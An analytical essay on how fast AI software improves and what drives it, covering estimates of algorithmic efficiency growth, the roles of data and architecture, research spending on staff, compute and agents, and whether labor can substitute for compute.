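Suppose a tree starts with 100 apples, half of them low, and humans have picked 80 evenly from the high and low branches. An agent that can reach only the low apples can quickly clear the 10 that remain. After that, a thousand more agents add nothing, because they all have the same reach. Humans go on picking the high apples at the same proportional rate as before until a stronger model arrives and reaches some of those too. Each new model therefore brings a one-time jump in progress. Adding a second copy of an agent may not increase a week's output the way adding a second person can, because both copies may find the same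 apples.

Cunningham and Shetty contrast these jumps with the lasting acceleration they attribute to standard models. The contrast is weaker for the law with β above 0, because a one-time doubling of R also speeds up progress only temporarily. A ends up 2^r times as high as it would have been, then grows at its old rate. The main difference is that doubling effort again gives another boost of the same size under the law, while adding more of the same agents gives almost none in the apple-picking model.

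Some evidence on how research effort improves algorithms comes from attempts to train small language models faster. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work on this problem for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but described them as real adjustments rather than groundbreaking research. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to reach a fixed level of performance in the least training time. Muon, a new optimizer invented by humans, cut that time by 21%, while two patches credited to AI systems saved about 1% each.

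That comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Muon arrived in October 2024, when a run took 31 minutes, and the contest record has since fallen to 1.4 minutes. Large gains were probably easier to find at the start. The model also describes only what agents could do in March 2026, when Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated their reach at between a week and a month of professional work. If new AI models arrive often enough, the separate jumps look like smooth progress. Human discoveries can also create new easy improvements, which the basic model ignores.

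The apple-picking model is more optimistic about human effort than the law is. If the apples left on the tree represent the compute still needed for a task, each unit of human effort cuts that compute by the same percentage no matter how much people have already found, which is equivalent to a β of 0.

### Is there a limit to working in parallel?

Under the law, adding enough researchers can speed up progress without limit. If λ is 0.5, a million times the effort makes progress a thousand times as fast, so a field would do a year's work in under nine hours. This is hard to believe if a single important experiment takes a week. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many engineers it had. The engineers would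 have to find, install and test improvements, and some of those steps have to wait for others.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes adding a variable for parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the raw inputs and the amount of input that can be used with current technology. With a low λ, extra researchers add less and less, whereas under Trammell's ceiling they add nothing beyond some point until the technology improves.

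One cause of the ceiling is that computations within a training run must happen in order. More chips allow more runs at once, but they don't necessarily make each run finish sooner. Another cause is the difficulty of coordination, since a million AI researchers would need a million useful things to do and a way to learn from each other's results. AI systems can coordinate more easily than people because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

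The original law still works if parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the raw inputs grow. If it improves more slowly, progress eventually falls behind the law's predictions, and past data would give little warning. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so historical estimates of λ describe a period when the ceiling hardly mattered. Those estimates may not apply to a company that suddenly has a million AI researchers.

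Nobody has measured the ceiling for AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as the nanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how much progress each team makes in a fixed time. A larger team also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so its progress could level off either because the agents duplicate each other's work or because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The experiment would need careful design to distinguish these two causes, and economists have the same difficulty separating λ from β.

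## How fast is AI software improving, and what is the improvement made of?

To estimate the return to research in frontier AI, a forecaster needs the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A. Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers measure its growth as a residual: the growth in capability that extra training compute does not explain. Their estimate therefore depends on how well they know each model's training compute and how much capability they think extra compute adds.

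### Two ways to measure a residual

One way is to fit an equation. In their 2025 work on benchmarks, Ho and colleagues used

C = k·log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of 2.72, and b is everything else. Their comparison of three Llama generations gave an average k of 0.168. They then calculated that b rose by 0.297 a year for frontier models. That gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168) each year, so A grew about sixfold a year. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on this scale, so software accounts for roughly half of the improvement and larger training runs for the rest.

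The estimated growth of A is very sensitive to the slope k. It is fourfold a year with Llama 2's slope of 0.20 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12. A lower k leaves more of the improvement unexplained by compute and makes each unexplained unit equivalent to more compute.

The other way is to fix a level of capability and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.) Scher drew a line through the record-setting models at each capability level. The median slope implies that A grew 16-fold a year, while a weighted average of the slopes implies 60-fold.

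This method needs no estimate of k, but few models set a record at any one level, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, A would grow more than 200-million-fold in a year.

Scher's figures also describe matching an existing capability, which is easier than reaching a new one. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation, and researchers usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That is a thirtyfold reduction, but it doesn't help anyone build a model better than the original.

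### How uncertain are the estimates?

The best-known estimate is an older one by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that A tripled each year. Their equation made A depend only on time, which assumes that all laboratories are equally efficient at any given moment. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this could bias the result in either direction. If developers with small budgets work hardest at saving compute, their models do better than their budgets would predict, so the estimate understates the usefulness of compute and overstates the residual. If the richest laboratories also have the best methods, the bias runs the other way.

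Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the 2024 estimate, discusses the objection in a 2026 review for Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower and calls this potentially devastating. If the factor of nine applies to the continuous growth rate, a yearly tripling becomes growth of about 13% a year. However, Whitfill's own estimate with Snodin and Becker (2025) was also threefold. The objection is a good reason to distrust the precision of the 2024 figure, but it doesn't show that the true figure is lower.

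| Estimate | What it covers | Growth of A per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across Llama generations) |
| Scher (2025) | Catch-up, including post-training | 16-fold to 60-fold; overall guess 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
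| Ho (2026) | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The last row is a judgment based on the earlier studies, and Ho suggests it could easily change. The estimates also share some errors, since Scher used Epoch AI's figures for training compute and Ho works at Epoch AI. A simple comparison gives some support to the lower figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the relation between compute and scores in other GPT models to calculate that A grew between twofold and fivefold a year.

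Ho's higher guess includes post-training. Most of the estimates only partly capture it, because companies publish little about how much compute it uses. In a separate study, Ho and Berg (2025) found that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. That gain came from one change in method, so it is weak evidence of a yearly trend.

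The range matters for forecasts because, over three years, twofold annual growth multiplies A by 8, while fiftyfold growth multiplies it by 125,000. At tenfold a year, in the middle of the range, A would have grown about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs, so some of the growth must come from something other than a long series of new algorithms.

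### Innovations that save more at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild the historical gain from its parts. Their target was the 22,000-fold growth in A over about a decade implied by the 2024 estimate.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model to measure its contribution. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older versions. These components included the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training, and the method of encoding word positions. They then measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made almost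 no difference.

All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to Transformers, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for three untested changes raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small to account for the overall improvement. Those three changes are better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

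To test whether the missing factor appears only in larger models, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and compared how quickly their losses fell as compute increased. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer can access every earlier token directly. In the current version of the study, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 29 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. In the first version, as described in Ho's review for Epoch AI, the figures were 6.3 and 26.

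Between the two points in the first version, compute rises thirtyfold and the gain rises about fourfold, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.6. If that continued up to 10^23 operations, the gain would pass 10,000-fold. Ho's extrapolation of the study's curves gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at that scale.

Most other innovations showed no such pattern. As compute grew, losses fell at nearly the same rate for a modern Transformer and for one built from components of around 2017, so the saving stayed about constant. The researchers identified one other scale-dependent innovation, a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. A 2020 recipe by Jared Kaplan and colleagues put most of any extra compute into parameters, while the Chinchilla recipe increases parameters and data equally. The two recipes roughly agree for small models,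 but the older one leaves larger models increasingly short of data. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute the older recipe wastes, rather than measuring it by experiment.

The current version of the study accounts for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, or almost 12 doublings, at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, its figure for a notable model in 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers supplies about 8.5 of these doublings, the Chinchilla recipe about 1.9, and everything else only 1.4. Two innovations thus provide 88% of the doublings, which is evidence for critics who think that progress depends on rare ideas.

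### When growth in compute looks like new insight

If an algorithm saves more compute at larger scales, A rises as developers scale up, even if nobody discovers anything new. Byrnes (2026) gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose Transformers beat LSTMs by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025, and researchers find no improvements in between. Anyone who measures progress against LSTMs will still record a tenfold gain over those seven years, because developers are using more compute on a discovery they already had.

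The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether software appears to improve. Training budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers keep training the same mixture-of-experts Transformer on budgets growing at this rate, its advantage over an LSTM rises by 63% a year. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

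This is a problem for the law of algorithmic progress, which attributes all growth in A to research effort. If some of the growth comes from larger training runs, estimates of r will be too high. In that case, a government that froze the size of training runs would also slow the growth of A, even if research continued as before, and the limit would remain effective for longer than it would if A kept tripling every year.

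The size of the error depends on how often researchers update the baseline. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's. In an invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. But if the company tests the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25, only a 2.5-fold gain. The inflation is modest because the comparison includes only one year's growth in compute, whereas a comparison with LSTMs includes all the growth since 2017. Companies could show how large the effect is by publishing both numbers.

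### How reliable is the decomposition?

The main weakness of the study by Gundlach and colleagues is its small scale. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the result for 2023 extends the curves across five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the total. Their 2026 ICML abstract gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The share from the two main innovations is much more stable. MIT FutureTech, the group that did most of the work, reported a share of 91% in its summary of the first version, although that figure was for a larger scale. The two innovations also still accounted for most of the total when the researchers varied the difference between the slopes by 25%.

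The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers well, and few made the same effort for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for SGD, an older optimizer that researchers long considered much worse than its successor, Adam, for training Transformers. Later work with carefully chosen settings found only a very small difference between the two.

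Even if the slopes are right, the decomposition leaves a 6.5-fold gap between its total and the 22,000-fold target. It also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho points out that capabilities then improved during a year when training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by scaling up old innovations. Better data would explain it more easily.

### How much of the progress is better data?

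Forecasters often use "algorithmic progress" to mean whatever progress remains after they subtract the contribution of compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that this name is misleading because most of that progress comes from better data. Developers used to train models on barely filtered web pages, but now use heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Their spending fits this account. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, according to Ho, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

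Spending shows that companies value data, but not how much compute it saves. Patel and Han estimated the savings directly by training small models on many combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from different years. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets are not comparable. At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These are yearly gains of 1.51-fold for data and 1.24-fold for recipes.

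Both changes together gave a compute saving of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying their separate savings of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, so the savings overlap considerably when expressed as compute. The choice of benchmarks also affects the split. The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, gave worse results than the older web-only dataset, probably because the tests mostly involve ordinary English. A programming test might have reversed that result.

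Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the recipes. Large training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and many of the recipes came from research on preventing this. Such work saves no compute in a small experiment, but without it developers could not use a large compute budget.

Patel and Han's results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han start in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, so its advantage over LSTMs does not appear in their figures. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and their test of loss on similar text would miss much of better data's effect on benchmark scores. Most plausibly, the Transformer explains most of the gain since 2012, and data explains most of the gain at small scale since 2019.

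### An attempt at a full breakdown

Byrnes tries to combine these sources and estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably saved less than a factor of ten in compute, or about 30% a year. This estimate allows up to threefold for mixture-of-experts, 1.5-fold for five components that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and twofold for anything they missed.

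The other sources of progress are harder to express as one growing multiplier. Methods that let a model handle much longer texts are important, but Byrnes found no good figure for their value. Engineers can make a training program run several times faster on a given chip, but this gain is limited because a chip can't exceed its rated speed. Better data helps by an unknown amount. Techniques such as training a model to reason at length let it do new things, so a saving in compute is a poor measure of their value.

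As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the reduction could combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, so they show only that the explanation is consistent. If they are about right, better algorithms and data together reduced the number of operations needed 40-fold in seven years. That is about 1.7-fold a year, close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured and far below the estimates for frontier models.

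Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic gains had reached about fourfold a year. Byrnes finds this implausible as a long-run rate, since it would mean a 16,000-fold gain in seven years, and suspects double counting. For example, if a company buys more chips, the share of capacity it can use might fall from 60% to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. Recording that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain while also counting the new chips at full value would count the same improvement twice. But Amodei may have meant only the current rate, and he sees results from inside a leading laboratory, while Byrnes has never trained a language model.

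### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Kaplan, from the same company, made a stronger claim in December 2026, writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan cites the low training compute of most 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. If capabilities rise while training compute stays modest, the residual must be large, and scaling up the Transformer can't account for it.

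Some of that progress happened after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. At the slope used earlier for Epoch's index, 6.5 points per natural-log unit, this ten-point gain is equivalent to a four- to fivefold increase in effective compute. Part of the gain may come from using more compute for reinforcement learning rather than from better methods.

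Millidge saw signs of the same change in 2025, after a period from 2022 to 2024 spent largely on scaling up models and data. Reinforcement learning had begun to work, leading laboratories were adopting larger changes to their architectures, and the Muon optimizer was gaining users. Data and algorithms are hard to separate even here, because reinforcement learning can strengthen successful behavior only if a model sometimes succeeds, and Millidge thinks better training data made models good enough for that.

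Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. This affects the other estimates of A, because researchers who overestimate a model's training compute attribute too much of its capability to compute rather than to A. If outsiders have overestimated compute by more for recent models than for older ones, A has grown faster than they think.

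## How much compute and labor goes into AI research, and what return does it earn?

On a steady path, the return to research, r, equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort, R. Estimates of A's recent growth center on threefold to tenfold a year. R is harder to measure because it combines researchers, chips and AI agents, which have no common unit. Economists therefore estimate R's growth by averaging the growth rates of these inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each.

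### Growth in staff and compute

Cunningham and colleagues collected two estimates of staff numbers at leading AI companies, which together cover 2022 to 2025. In both, staff numbers grew two- to threefold a year. The estimates include all employees, because companies rarely disclose how many do research. A company with a new product to sell may well hire salespeople faster than researchers, in which case these figures overstate the growth in research staff.

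For compute, the same economists use an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI has since reported that it grew more slowly, by 2.6-fold in a year. But the leading companies may be increasing their share of the world's chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* listed compute spending as growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

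Those sums also include the cost of serving customers, and they measure spending rather than computation. If the price of computation fell 30% a year, a company that quadrupled its spending in one year would get 5.7 times as much computation.

### Final training runs and everything else

Only a small part of a company's research and development compute goes into the final training runs of its released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including roughly $500 million on final training runs. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that $500 million. Epoch estimated that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million.

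Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final training runs took 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times as large as either company's, so the pattern does not depend on having a budget that large. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar ratio for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

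Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's higher training share of spending also depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video model, Hailuo. Excluding Hailuo's training costs lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

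The other 90% of OpenAI's compute covers synthetic data and models that the company never released, as well as experiments. The split is also of spending, not operations, and chips tend to do less useful work per hour in research, where jobs fail and researchers pause to fix them. If research used chips half as efficiently as final runs did, a final run with 10% of the spending would perform 18% of the operations.

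A larger gap in the evidence is that there is only one such estimate per company, covering about a year. Outsiders can't tell whether a company's experimental compute grows faster or slower than its total compute, so forecasters usually assume both grow at the same rate.

### AI systems as a research input

Until 2026, a forecaster could ignore AI systems as an input to research. In July of that year, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI models to write and test code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the share itself, but it must have started at 1% or less, since a share cannot exceed 100%.

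OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August, agents in the research organization worked a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The average must therefore have been at least $940 a day, or about $235,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its prices, but the amount is now comparable to a salary.

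Some of the growth came in a burst. Median spending was near zero in February and about $150 a day in June, then roughly quadrupled by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer, guesses that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the burst looks like one of the jumps in the apple-picking model.

OpenAI acknowledges that none of this measures how much research the agents accomplish. Researchers were each running more experiments, but they also had more compute. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention over half the time, and planning made up a tiny fraction of their output. It would therefore be wrong to add 3.1 agent-days to one human day and conclude that labor has quadrupled.

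### Why spending shares can stand in for elasticities

To combine these inputs, a forecaster needs the elasticity of R with respect to each one. Companies do not publish these elasticities, but their budgets provide some evidence. If another dollar of chips added more research effort than another dollar of salaries, a company could get more research effort for the same money by hiring slightly fewer people and renting more chips. A company that minimizes cost keeps shifting money between the inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research effort.

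Suppose such a company spends $60 of every $100 on compute and $40 on staff. One percent more compute costs 60 cents, and one percent more staff costs 40 cents. Since an extra dollar has the same effect whether it is spent on compute or staff, the extra compute adds 1.5 times as much research effort as the extra staff. If 1% more of both inputs raises R by 1%, the elasticities must be 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the spending shares.

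In symbols, let X_i be the quantity of input i and p_i its price. Minimizing cost requires p_i = μ·∂R/∂X_i, with the same multiplier μ for every input. The spending share of input i is then

S_i = p_i·X_i / Σ p_j·X_j = (∂R/∂X_i)·X_i / Σ (∂R/∂X_j)·X_j

If R has constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles R), the last denominator equals R and the whole expression is the elasticity of R with respect to X_i. This assumption is harmless because R has no natural unit and the exponent λ captures any diminishing returns to total effort.

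The growth rate of research effort is therefore an average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending:

g_R = S_L·g_L + S_E·g_E + S_K·g_K

Here L is human researchers, E is experimental compute and K is inference compute used for research.

AI companies treat compute as an input they can move to its best use. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to Astra in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analyzed fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used the chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

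Even if a company uses its chips well, the spending share understates the elasticity of compute when the company cannot rent as many chips as it wants at the going price. An extra dollar of compute would then add more research than an extra dollar of pay. Managers can also misjudge how much each input helps. Cunningham and colleagues accept this, but argue that the shares are still informative because they reflect what the company believes about its own research. That is reasonable, though a belief about the value of ten times more chips is less reliable than one about the next thousand. The calculation also assumes that the shares stay roughly constant as the inputs grow, which depends on how easily chips can replace researchers.

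### A worked estimate of r

Take two figures reported for OpenAI in 2024, $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. They give labor a share of 41% and compute a share of 59%. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold, then R grows by a factor of

2.5^0.41 × 3.3^0.59 ≈ 2.9

If A triples each year, r is ln 3 / ln 2.9, or about 1. If A grows tenfold each year, r is about 2.1, so each doubling of research effort produces about two doublings of A instead of one.

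Neither of the two spending figures is a very reliable measure of OpenAI's research inputs. The $1 billion comes from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which include projections for the rest of that year. According to Epoch AI, press reports of these documents listed $3 billion for training compute and, separately, $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was "amortized", or spread over several years of accounts, so it is only part of what OpenAI spent. Epoch assumed two years and estimated the full amount at $2 billion, which together with the $3 billion gives the $5 billion total. After subtracting final training runs, about $4.5 billion remains for research, several times the figure in the example.

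The $700 million has no comparable documentation and is best treated as an assumption, and it may be much too low. Ars Technica's *Leaked financial docs show OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a year* reports that OpenAI's audited research and development expense was $7.81 billion in 2024. Subtracting Epoch's $5 billion for compute leaves $2.8 billion for staff and everything else. Probably not all of that was pay, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's staff earned only about $1 billion over roughly the last five months of 2025, when the company was larger.

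These errors hardly affect r. Staff and compute grow at similar rates, so any weighted average of the two lies between 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold. The table shows the result for other spending shares, including those Epoch AI collected for MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025, and for the elasticities Douglas and Verstyuk inferred for American research organizations.

| Basis for the shares | Compute share | Yearly growth of R | r if A grows 3-fold | r if A grows 10-fold |
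|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example: $1 billion compute, $700 million pay | 59% | 2.9-fold | 1.02 | 2.13 |
| OpenAI 2024: $4.5 billion compute, $700 million pay | 87% | 3.2-fold | 0.95 | 1.99 |
| OpenAI 2024: $4.5 billion compute, $2.8 billion other costs | 62% | 3.0-fold | 1.01 | 2.12 |
| MiniMax 2025 | 75% | 3.1-fold | 0.98 | 2.05 |
| Z.ai 2025 | 72% | 3.1-fold | 0.98 | 2.06 |
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 20% | 2.6-fold | 1.13 | 2.37 |

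The Chinese figures count final runs as compute and all employees as staff, but correcting for that would change little. The AI companies spend most of their budgets on compute, whereas the ordinary research organizations in the last row spend most of theirs on labor.

The two estimates of r depend more on the inputs' growth rates than on their shares. If staff doubles each year and compute grows 2.6-fold, R grows 2.3-fold and the estimates rise to 1.3 and 2.7. If a company triples its staff and gets 5.7 times as much compute each year, its R grows 4.4-fold and the estimates fall to 0.7 and 1.6. The second case resembles Anthropic, but A comes from the whole field, so one fast-growing company's effort is probably the wrong comparison.

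OpenAI's accounts allow a separate check without headcounts. Growth in R equals growth in research spending minus growth in input prices. Ars Technica gives OpenAI's research and development expense for 2025 as $19.18 billion, 2.5 times the 2024 figure. If pay per person rose by 10%, computation became 30% cheaper and compute made up 60% of spending, R grew 2.9-fold, as in the example. If the price of computation did not change, R grew 2.4-fold. The 60% share is plausible for 2025 too, since Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, $10.59 billion for research and development that year, or 55% of the total.

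### How much confidence does the estimate deserve?

Most of the uncertainty in r comes from A. Ho's 80% interval for A's growth is twofold to fiftyfold a year, which, with R growing 2.9-fold a year, gives an r between 0.6 and 3.6. That r could be lower still if part of A's growth comes from larger training runs rather than research. Cunningham and colleagues read Gundlach and colleagues' work as implying that A grows 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, for pretraining alone. Those rates would give an r of about 0.4 and 0.85, respectively.

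Cunningham and colleagues use an r of 1, based on threefold growth in both A and R. But the threefold estimate for A comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, while most of the data on staff and compute is newer. If research effort grew more slowly in that earlier period, r was higher than 1. The tenfold estimate covers more recent progress, so it matches the dates of the inputs better, but it is mostly one researcher's judgment.

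Dividing the two growth rates also assumes that A is near its steady path, which was probably false for the chess program Stockfish. The assumption is safer for AI because research effort grows much faster. Even if λ were as low as Stockfish's, half of any gap from the steady path would close in about 20 months, compared with almost eight years for Stockfish.

That reassurance applies only while the trend in effort is steady, and AI agents may be changing that trend. Their effect on R is easy to exaggerate. If a company raises inference for research from 0.1% to 10% of its research budget, with prices and other spending unchanged, inference grows 111-fold but the total budget grows by only 11%. Since the last dollar spent on each input adds equally to R, R also rises by about 11%. Applying the final 10% share to the whole 111-fold increase would give 60%, which is too high because it treats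 inference as if it had been 10% of the budget from the start. The 11% leaves out improvements in the models, though, so R rises by more if a dollar of inference buys a more capable agent in August than in January.

### What companies would have to publish

The most useful missing number is the share of research spending that goes to AI inference. OpenAI has published its growth but not its level, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the level from any company. Without it, we can't tell whether inference is still a minor expense after a 100-fold increase or a large part of the research effort.

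They also ask companies to count researchers and engineers separately, and to publish several years of experimental compute, broken down by type. Total spending would also help if each company published a price index for its own inputs, because no standard index suits AI research, where computation gets cheaper every year and wages do not. On the output side, publishing the training compute of models released since 2024 would narrow the estimates of A, which would improve the estimate of r more than any budget figure could.

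Some of the financial data may come from the filings that companies must publish before selling shares on the stock market. Denain and Wu got their best figures from the filings of MiniMax and Z.ai, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, is the American equivalent. Companies must report their total research and development expense in such filings, but they can omit how compute was split between experiments and final training runs.

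## Can researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

A company with plenty of researchers but too few chips can design experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models and stop unpromising runs early. How much this can make up for the shortage depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and experimental compute. Budgets do not reveal σ, because spending shares show only the effect of a small change in each input.

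### The CES function and its ceiling

Economists usually combine the two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

R = [γ·E^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E is experimental compute, L is research labor (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. If both inputs start at 1, γ is also the initial elasticity of R with respect to compute, so compute's share of a company's spending is a rough estimate of γ. Some papers report ρ instead of σ, where σ = 1/(1−ρ). The inputs are substitutes if ρ is positive and complements if it is negative. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = E^γ·L^(1−γ), in which each input's elasticity stays constant as it grows.

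If ρ is negative, adding labor while compute stays fixed can raise research effort only up to a limit. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, and R approaches γ^(1/ρ)·E. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, times the starting research effort. The table shows how much R grows with labor when compute is fixed and the weights are equal.

| Labor multiplied by | σ = 0.7 (ρ = −0.43) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 1 (ρ = 0) | σ = 2.58 (ρ = 0.61) |
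|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 10 | 32 | 330 |
| 100,000 | 5.0 | 20 | 316 | 32,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

The ceiling is also sensitive to γ. With a ρ of −0.2, it falls from 32 to 14 if compute's weight is 59%, its share in the example based on OpenAI's 2024 spending, and to below 8 if the weight is two-thirds. If λ is 0.39, as Erdil and colleagues found for computer chess, even 32 times the research effort would make progress only about four times as fast.

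### An estimate from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies responded to prices. When computation gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimizes cost uses more compute per researcher, and the strength of that response reveals σ:

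ln(E/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of computation. If the price of computation halves relative to wages, compute per researcher rises 1.4-fold when σ is 0.5, twofold when σ is 1 and fourfold when σ is 2.

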